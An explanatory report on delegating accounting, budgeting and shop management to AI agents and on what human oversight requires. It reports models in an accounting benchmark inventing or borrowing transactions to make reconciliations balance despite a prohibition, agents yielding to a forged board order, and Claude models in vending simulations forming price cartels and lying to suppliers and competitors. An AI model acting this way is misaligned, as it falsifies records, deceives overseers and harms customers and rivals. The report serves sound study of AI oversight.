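# AI systems in corporate finance, business strategy, lawmaking and military planning: what is delegated and who can still check it

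## What it means to hand an institution's work to AI, and what oversight requires

Companies, government departments and armed forces have begun to use AI systems for work such as keeping accounts, drafting regulations and preparing military operations. Delegation here means giving an AI system a task or decision that a member of the institution used to handle. Much of the work goes to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as software, email or payments. Laws and ethical guidelines commonly call for human oversight of these systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects.

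### Degrees of delegation

A finance manager writing a company's budget for the next quarter might ask an AI system for last year's travel costs, a sales forecast, and some options for closing a shortfall. The AI is then a decision support system, which is software that gathers information and proposes options while a person formally decides. Alternatively, the AI might draft the whole budget, but no department can spend anything until the manager signs it. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that nothing takes effect until a person approves it.

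The company could also let an agent set the budget, release the money and shift funds as invoices arrive, while the manager follows a dashboard and steps in if something looks wrong. That puts a human "on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Or the agent could do the same work while a second AI system follows the dashboard, and the manager hears only about the items the second system flags.

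All four methods might produce the same budget, but they differ in when a person could catch a mistake: while writing it, before the money moves, after the money moves, or only if the second AI system notices.

Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs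 and press an emergency off-switch.

To show that these are choices, Feng and colleagues imagine one request handled at all five levels with the same AI model, tools and computer. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the operator level, the agent suggests search queries while the user does the research; at the observer level, it returns a finished report with its own data analysis and charts. Morris and colleagues, whose scale *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, instead tie higher autonomy to advancing capability. Separating the two, as Feng and colleagues do, seems more useful for an institution, because even a very capable system can be required to ask before each payment. If a company removes that requirement, it has made a decision for which somebody can be held to account.

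Feng and colleagues' "approver" is a weaker safeguard than a human in the loop, because the agent decides everything that is not on the list of consequential actions. If the list covers payments above $50,000, no person reviews a payment of $49,000. Their "user" can also be another AI system, so an approval step does not guarantee that a person is involved in the decision.

### What an overseer needs

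An overseer needs information, skill, time and authority. Suppose an AI budgeting agent charges the whole cost of a three-year software licence to a single quarter, finds a shortfall that does not exist, and cuts staff training to close it. A manager who sees only departmental totals cannot find the error. A manager who can open every line but knows no accounting will read the licence entry and think it is correct. A trained accountant with full access who receives the budget twenty minutes before the board meets will probably not reach that line. An accountant who finds the error but can object only in a comment box that nobody reads cannot stop the cut.

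In each case the other three things were present but did not help. An oversight gap exists where nobody in the institution has what they need to find and correct an AI system's error.

Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar list by asking when a person can reduce a risk. They require causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of the possible remedies), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds to authority, and epistemic access to information. Causal power excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. They leave skill out of the definition because, they argue, competence is what makes a person likely to meet the conditions. They treat time pressure as something that undermines the conditions, since a reviewer with a few seconds cannot learn enough and an override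 available for only a split second does not count as one.

Two of the four conditions for oversight, self-control and intentions, are easy to overlook in an office. Self-control includes staying attentive, and Sterz and colleagues doubt that a normal person can do this while overseeing, for example, a fleet of self-driving vehicles that gives them nothing to react to for hours. Intentions can go wrong when one employee holds two roles. Their example is a personnel manager who must guard against unfair AI recommendations but also invite only the best-looking candidates. A finance manager who checks an AI system's work but whose bonus depends on closing the books early would face a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds that interface designers cannot rule out ill will but can make the job motivating enough that people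 want to do it well. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition a given job requires.

### Why automation wears the overseer down

Automation tends to remove what an overseer needs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also step in when the automatic system fails.

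Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, and they no longer get it. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to diagnose a fault, because people retrieve knowledge well only when they use it often. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average just when lack of practice has left them with less. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would never acquire. The same worry applies to a finance department. If an agent prepares every routine budget, junior analysts will one day have to judge unusual budgets without having learned on routine ones.

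Monitoring is no easier. According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

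Bainbridge's remedies are expensive or slow the work down: a period of manual control in every shift, simulators, systems whose failures are obvious, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training. Some of her argument is weaker for office work, because budgets don't fail in seconds and she thought people were impressive problem solvers when not rushed. But an institution can remove that advantage by giving one reviewer an afternoon to check what a department used to produce in a month.

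People also come to trust a reliable system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and experimenters have studied it for decades. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for the overseer to attend to something else. The bias can lead to rubber-stamping, or formal approval without real examination.

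When Anthropic launched "auto mode" for Claude Code, its AI programming agent, the agent's standard setting was to ask the user's permission before every file change and system command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The figure comes from the vendor, which was arguing for fewer such requests, and it doesn't show that users approve carelessly. If 97% of the requested actions were harmless, a perfectly alert user would approve 97% of them. Judging how well users check the agent would require knowing how many of the harmful actions they stopped.

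People also stop approving actions altogether. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Well-founded trust or boredom could explain the rise. Either way, these users moved from the second budget to the third, possibly without anyone in their institution deciding that they should.

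### Who answers when nobody was in control

Some errors will get through, and philosophers ask who is then responsible. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. For machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If a candle burns down a house during proper use, the user is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user did not agree to handle explosions.

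Machines that learn make it harder to divide responsibility between manufacturer and operator. Matthias imagines an adaptive office lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The lift had adjusted its own program to the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this particular behaviour, and no operator ordered it. This is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible because no one could foresee or control what the system did. Matthias argues that experts cannot check every such machine's decisions, because companies use these machines where no expert is available, or where the machine has more information than any supervisor or acts faster than one could.

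The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might still be to blame for selling the lift without proper warnings, and the same would be true of a company that installs an agent it has not tested. Unlike his lift, today's AI models usually do not keep retraining themselves while in use. But he also points out that the makers of a neural network cannot directly see what it has learned and must infer it from tests, and this still applies to today's models.

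Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, which are also the conditions of moral responsibility. A manager who could neither see nor correct the licence error was therefore not a real overseer and does not deserve the blame for it.

When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may well be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, and the technology and the organisation behind it are protected.

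Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was primarily to blame. Elish does not dispute that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the headlines left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the plant's filters.

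The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows the skill problem Bainbridge had described. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving in control two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They failed to carry out a standard stall recovery. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

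Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common it is. She also includes a counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public only after nearly two years, when investigators had already traced the fault.

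### When AI builds, operates and checks

A person wrote each rule in an ordinary payroll program, so an auditor can read the rule, test it and ask its author what it was for. Matthias already saw this changing with programs evolved by other programs, which put machine-made code between the programmer and the product. If one AI system writes the budgeting agent, the agent runs the budget and a third system reviews it, an auditor may find nobody who ever understood why the licence was assigned to a single quarter.

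An arrangement like the fourth budget is already in use. In March 2026 Anthropic launched an automatic mode for Claude Code in which, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* puts it, "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf", with further safeguards monitoring actions before they run. In August the company made this the default on several of its plans, though users can change it. Anthropic reports that the automatic check matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. That is plausible, since people lose concentration during repetitive checks and software does not, and Bainbridge also thought that monitoring required an automatic alarm. But the company has a commercial interest in the result (it also reports that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more code changes), and it is easy to outperform reviewers who approve nearly everything.

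Using a second AI system to check the first adds the risk of correlated errors, where both systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases and so one fails to catch the other's. Suppose the budgeting agent gets one entry in 100 wrong and the checker misses one error in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the errors, one wrong entry in 1,000 survives. But if both systems learned the same mistaken rule about licences, the checker passes every licence error, and the company's records still show that the entries were checked. Human colleagues also share blind spots, which is partly why companies hire outside auditors. A checker built on the same model as the agent is less independent than an outside auditor. If people stop learning the work because AI does both the work and the checking, they may also lose the ability to take it back. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis extends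 this possibility to whole societies.

Five questions help to locate the gap in any particular case:

- What did the institution delegate, and to what degree?
- Who could check the work, with what information, skill and authority?
- How much time did that person have for the amount of work to be checked?
- What went wrong?
- Who answered for it?

In the budget with the licence error, the fourth, the company had delegated the allocation of its money to AI. The entry went only to the second AI system, which accepted it. The manager could have checked it at any time during the quarter but had no reason to. Staff lost their training, and the manager, whose name is on the budget, will have to explain why.

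## Corporate finance: AI agents that keep the books and move money

An accountant would normally have a chance to find an error like the misplaced software licence at the end of the month, when a company closes its books. Lee's *AI In Accounting* describes the close as making sure that the company's records match what the bank statements show, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers. Any remaining errors go into the reports that managers, lenders, investors and tax authorities rely on.

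### How a company closes its books

Finance staff record the month's transactions and assign each one to an account, such as rent, wages or sales. Then they reconcile the ledger, which means comparing it with a record somebody else keeps. If the ledger shows $80,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows $79,400, someone has to explain the $600 difference. The cause might be a customer's deposit that has not reached the bank, or a payment to a supplier that nobody entered in the ledger.

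Next, the staff adjust the accounts. Under accrual accounting, a company counts income when it earns it and costs when it uses what it bought, regardless of when the cash moves. A three-year licence that costs $36,000 should therefore appear as $1,000 a month, and electricity used in March is a March cost even if the bill arrives in April. Finally, the staff produce the financial reports and explain to managers why the figures differ from the budget.

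The treasury department manages the cash itself. It makes sure the company has enough money in the right accounts and currencies to pay its staff and suppliers, releases the payments, arranges loans, invests spare cash and guards against swings in exchange rates. An accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry with another entry, but money sent to a fraudster may never come back.

Software companies now design agents for most of this work. The catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes agents that calculate accruals, post depreciation, check account balances for completeness, trace the causes of posting errors and match invoices between companies in the same group. Some only propose a correction, while the invoice matching is meant to eliminate manual reconciliation. Vendors also offer treasury agents that can execute company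 payments within set limits. A catalogue shows what an agent is designed to do, but it doesn't show whether any company trusts the agent to work alone.

### What companies have put into use

Observer's *Goldman Sachs’ Information Chief Marco Argenti Deepens A.I. Push with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs was using Anthropic's Claude model mainly in its accounting and compliance departments. Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, discussed the work with CNBC in February 2026. He compared Claude to "a digital co-worker" for complex, process-heavy jobs.

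One of those jobs is trade accounting, the work that follows the purchase or sale of, say, a bond. Staff record the trade, agree its details with the other party, and check that the cash and the bond both arrived. Rule-based software can handle trades when both parties' records match, and people spend their time on the exceptions, such as a price that differs by a few cents. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes a design in which Claude agents work on exceptions alongside rule-based systems and human overseers.

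American Banker, however, writes of "plans" for trade accounting, while Observer describes a model already in use. Some part of Goldman's accounting department was evidently using Claude by February 2026, but these reports do not establish that agents were booking trades without approval. Figures for other banks are even vaguer. Observer reports that JPMorgan Chase has more than 500 uses for AI, and gives customer service, idea generation and marketing as examples. It also cites an Nvidia survey in which 42% of financial services respondents were either using or assessing AI agents, but that figure does not show how many were using them.

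OpenAI has not yet automated the closing of its own accounts. In *What building an AI-native finance function taught me*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), says the company is "still building toward" a "zero-day close", in which accounts are always reconciled and up to date. In her design, AI drafts an explanation of each difference from the budget and flags exceptions, and finance staff validate the numbers and sign off. One tool already in use drafts answers to investors' questions, and the investor relations team reads and edits them. These are decision support systems, although OpenAI has a commercial incentive to present them as more than that.

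Mercor recruits experts to train and test AI models. According to Fortune (2026), its finance team of three uses agents from the accounting software company Rillet to manage a business with more than $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. Fortune attributes this claim to the company, and Mercor is one of Rillet's showcase customers. The headcount doesn't show how much work outside accountants do or how many of the agents' entries anyone reads.

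Some earlier attempts to automate bookkeeping have gone wrong. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes ScaleFactor, a start-up that raised $100 million to automate bookkeeping. Forbes alleged that the company had hired cheap bookkeepers in the Philippines and passed their work off as AI. Bench, which had nearly 40,000 customers, tried for 13 years to automate its bookkeeping and suddenly shut down its platform in December 2024.

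The evidence is better for accountants who use AI as an assistant. Choi and Xie studied firms with AI-assisted bookkeeping software. According to Public Accountant's summary of their results, accountants who used the software finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average and moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to quality checks and client communication. Quality did not fall, but these accountants were still there to correct the software.

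### What happened when AI models closed a real company's books

In 2025 Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested what models do when nobody corrects them. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The researchers compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant.

Members of the team explained the design in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. They supplied the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions so that a model could look up how the company had treated similar items. The model could search the records, run code and write new tools for itself. It closed the books one month at a time. The team cleared the model's working memory at the start of each month, but the model could look up its earlier decisions and had to continue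 from the balances it had left.

After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Penrose findings quoted in Public Accountant. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The team said Claude and Grok 4 stayed within the range of the accountant's results for the first few months, but Lee notes that some other models could not close even one month. Penrose ran each experiment three times and plotted only the most accurate run, so a typical run was probably worse.

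Many errors were ordinary. Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, although hosting was part of the cost of providing the company's service. A critic in the discussion objected that no accountant could know this without asking. The team replied that the past transactions contained examples, which the models often, but not always, followed. Lee adds that the models struggled with accruals and depreciation and tended to fall back on recording cash as it came and went.

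The models' behaviour was more worrying at the reconciliation step, where they had to explain any gap between the ledger and the bank statement before moving on. When they could not find the cause, some invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. One log includes the line "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The team had explicitly forbidden this, which reduced the cheating at first, but the models eventually ignored the instruction. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing the test used to measure the work without doing the work.

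Human bookkeepers also invent transactions to make accounts balance, and call the false entry a plug. But an employer can dismiss a bookkeeper who does this, and most bookkeepers know it. The models' reconciliations also showed no remaining difference, which is exactly what a busy reviewer would look for.

### Why a carried-forward error is worse than a bad month

Even a very accurate agent may still get a monthly close wrong during a year. If each close has a 0.99 probability of being right, independently of the others, the probability that all twelve are right is 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.886. If the probability for each close is 0.95, the probability for the year falls to about 0.54.

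An error in one month carries into the next, however, because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Suppose that each close has a 0.95 probability of adding no new error. If every month started from clean books, the company could expect 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 wrong months a year. If nobody corrects errors, the books for month *k* are right only when all *k* closes so far were right, which has probability 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. Adding these probabilities from January to December gives an expected 8.7 correct months and 3.3 wrong ones, more than five times the 0.6 expected with clean starts. If the probability is 0.99, carrying errors forward raises the expected number of wrong months from 0.12 to 0.75.

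This still assumes that old errors do not cause new ones. The $600 difference from earlier could have come from a payment to a supplier that nobody entered. If an agent can't find that payment and copies an old $600 customer refund into the month instead, the ledger will agree with the bank. But the books will show a refund that the customer never received, and they will still show $600 owed to the supplier, so the treasury may pay the bill twice. The next month's bank reconciliation will start with no difference, so it won't reveal either mistake.

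The Penrose team saw something similar. In one case, a bank account's opening balance differed from the statement by more than $100,000. The models tended either to ignore such gaps or to make a quick first attempt at fixing them without removing duplicates, and each wrong balance made the following month harder. Claude also tended to give up on a tool after two or three failures, even when Claude had just fixed the fault.

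Errors matter somewhat less in real books than in this calculation. Some cancel out, as when a bill is recorded in March instead of April, and accountants accept small ones. Human review also stops errors from carrying forward. If an agent has a 0.95 chance of handling each month correctly and an accountant restores clean books every three months, the expected number of wrong months over a year falls from 3.3 to about 1.2. This assumes the accountant finds every error, including entries the agent made in order to pass the check.

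### A newer test, and a reconciliation that balanced

The models in AccountingBench are now more than a year old. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones in July 2026 on 160 tasks from ten invented companies. Experienced accountants wrote and solved every task and listed the points a correct answer had to contain, about 14 per task on average. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 56.4% of the points.

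Each model attempted each task eight times. The best model got 21.5% of the tasks right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% entirely right on all eight attempts. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct result.

A reconciliation can balance and still be wrong. When a law firm pays a client's costs in advance and expects to be repaid, it should record the payment as an asset. In one task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to check a firm's list of these advances against the ledger. It found zero in both and reported that they agreed. However, the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, so the amount was missing from both. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the cost, and it took the zero balance as a sign that nothing needed correcting.

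Most failures of the three best models came from bad reasoning about documents they had found. Claude Fable 5, for instance, accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes models that spot a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final entry. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a computing budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50, so a company that spent less on its AI accountant would get much worse books.

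Mercor built the test with Ramp, and both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. AI developers pay Mercor for experts who train and test their models, and Ramp sells finance software. The researchers also chose tasks that three leading models had done badly on, which makes the scores lower than they would be on typical work. They left out tasks in which the model needs to ask a person a question, although knowing when to ask is part of an accountant's job. Still, their conclusion that such agents "cannot yet close the books unsupervised" seems to conflict with the story of Mercor's own finance team, unless three people can supervise the accounts of a business that size.

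DualEntry, another seller of accounting software, reports higher scores on a different set of tasks. Its chief financial officer, Chun, reports 79.2% for the best of 19 models, compared with 39.8% for the much older GPT-4. In August 2026, DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* ranked Grok 4.5 first among 42 models, at 84.2%. The models are improving, but Chun found that they did worse on bank reconciliation and the monthly close, the steps meant to catch mistakes made elsewhere.

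### What the existing controls are worth

Finance departments had controls long before AI, because people also make mistakes and steal. The oldest is separation of duties. An employee who can both add a supplier and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay herself, so companies give these jobs to different people and have a third person reconcile the bank account.

A company should separate its agents' duties in the same way, because an agent that cannot release money cannot complete a fraud alone, even if an attacker takes control of it. Separation does less to catch errors of judgement, because two agents running on the same model are prone to the same mistakes. Text hidden in an invoice to mislead the agent that enters it could also mislead the agent that approves it.

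The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes top executives of companies listed in the United States personally responsible for their companies' financial reports. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. WorldCom's managers had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as assets. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also examine them. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the act was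 wilful.

These duties stay with the executives when an agent prepares the accounts. The law therefore largely settles who answers for an error and gives executives a strong reason to ask how the agents work, but it does not help them find the error. A chief financial officer who sees a balanced reconciliation with a document attached to every entry has no particular reason to doubt it, and can honestly sign a report that is wrong. Still, she has more control than the pilots Elish describes as moral crumple zones, because she can refuse to let an agent post entries until somebody has tested it.

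External auditors look for material misstatements, usually by testing a sample of entries against evidence. US auditing standards treat evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from within the company. Independent evidence matters more when agents prepare both the entry and its supporting documents. An auditor who gets the balance directly from the bank would catch an invented payment, whatever documents the agent had attached to it. The balance would not reveal the law firm's error, because the firm had paid the $23,500. To find that error, an auditor would have to choose the right bills to test and read the agreement that the model had skipped. An annual audit may also come many months after the first close that contains an error.

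Friar recommends that every AI output link to a reliable source, and that finance staff authorise every change to an approved forecast. Both are sensible, but a link shows only that a source exists. Some of the unrelated transactions in AccountingBench were real. A reviewer still has to judge whether the source supports the entry, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Chun thinks a 20% error rate is manageable only with validation and review between the model and the books. He sells software with these features, but the APEX-Accounting results also support his view.

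Banks also have guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model, for example to score borrowers. US supervisors have published this guidance since 2011, and it covers testing, independent validation, monitoring and products bought from vendors. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a new version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from its scope. It adds that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

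An opinion article in American Banker complains that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion more narrowly and says banks must still manage these tools under the general expectations for risk management and governance. That seems right, but those expectations are less specific about what to test than the validation guidance, which covers a conventional statistical model that estimates loan losses but not an agent that books the loans.

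### When finance staff have AI write their tools

Finance employees also use AI to write software, which may then produce figures for years. Friar describes a colleague on OpenAI's finance team who had never coded but used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a tool that turns the monthly advertising forecast into weekly and daily plans, allowing for weekdays and holidays. Friar writes that everyone on the team now builds such tools.

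The people who know the problem best can shape the solution this way without waiting for the engineering department. They can check whether the results look plausible, but they usually can't read the code. If the tool above counts a public holiday twice, the daily figures may still add up to the approved monthly total, and marketing managers will spend money on the wrong days. Companies have had similar trouble with spreadsheets for decades, but the person who wrote a spreadsheet formula could normally explain it.

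If a bank employee built such a tool, the model-risk guidance might cover neither the tool nor the AI that wrote it. The OCC excludes generative AI, as well as simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A forecasting tool that used statistical methods would count as a model, but someone would have to recognize it as one, and an employee who cannot read the code may not.

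In July 2026, Goldman Sachs's technology chief was praising the tools that traders had built with AI coding agents, according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026). But by early November, the bank had restricted Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). Goldman was about to take Anthropic public, so it had little commercial reason to cast doubt on Claude Code.

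Unlike Goldman, BNY lets all its staff build tools. Harrison (2026), in *Goldman’s shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, expects more institutions to follow Goldman and thinks they have good reasons. A prototype only has to work for the person who made it, while a tool in daily use has to keep working despite unusual data, changes in other systems and the departure of its author. Goldman's engineers are better placed to check for these problems. But a trader is more likely to notice that a tool has priced a bond wrongly, so the engineers will still need traders to test what they build.

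## Business strategy: AI shop managers, AI chief executives and AI board members

Business decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge and whom to trust, are harder to check than ledger entries. An accountant can usually tell whether an entry is right, but it may take months to find out whether a business decision was good. Since 2025, researchers have had AI agents run small businesses to see how they handle such decisions, and a few investment companies have brought AI systems into their boardrooms.

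### Project Vend: a shop run by Claude

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, acted as the wholesaler and charged Claudius by the hour for restocking the fridge. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged Claudius on Slack and immediately tried to make it misbehave.

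The shop lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, other employees wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss. Claudius also missed easy profits, as when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

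Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and said it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to grant requests. Claudius also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not establish what caused this.

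### An AI chief executive for the AI shopkeeper

A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), describes the results after Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the set-up. They moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

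They also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Anthropic hoped this would stop the discounts and free gifts.

Weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both cost the shop the whole price of a sale. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive.

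As with the approvals in Claude Code, the rate alone does not prove carelessness, but Cash also made clear mistakes. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

In December 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the two agents in their newsroom. The agents started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claudius also received a fake document in which the company's board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. According to a passage of the newspaper's account quoted on Hacker News, Claudius passed the message to Cash, who gave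 in after the two discussed it. Everything in the machine was then free.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A polite customer with a sad story could persuade Claudius, and Claudius could then persuade Cash with the same story. Cash also depended on Claudius for much of what it knew about the shop. The employee who stopped the onion contract had knowledge that neither agent had used.

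The experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from the shared model, because Anthropic did not compare Cash with a manager built on another company's model. Firmer instructions later fixed some of Cash's faults, such as chatting with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, while customers were growing tired of asking for deals. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A procedure like this may work better for a company than an AI boss, because customers can't persuade the agent to make an exception unless it is free to skip the procedure.

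### Vending-Bench: higher profits and worse manners

Experiments in real shops are slow, so Andon Labs also runs simulated ones. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

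In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had beaten its main rivals earlier in the year, had $8,018. Andon Labs found that the best models kept working at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices from suppliers.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra made about a quarter of that. The human figure is an estimate, not a measured result from people running the vending machine. Andon Labs also calculates that the record has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000, but AI progress has often not been linear.

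Andon Labs also lets several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, and bottled water rose to $3. The model also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. When competitors badly needed stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

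Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models, and that Andon Labs initially found none of the earlier deception. The model also earned less. Deception returned in Claude Fable 5, the next model that Andon Labs described. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

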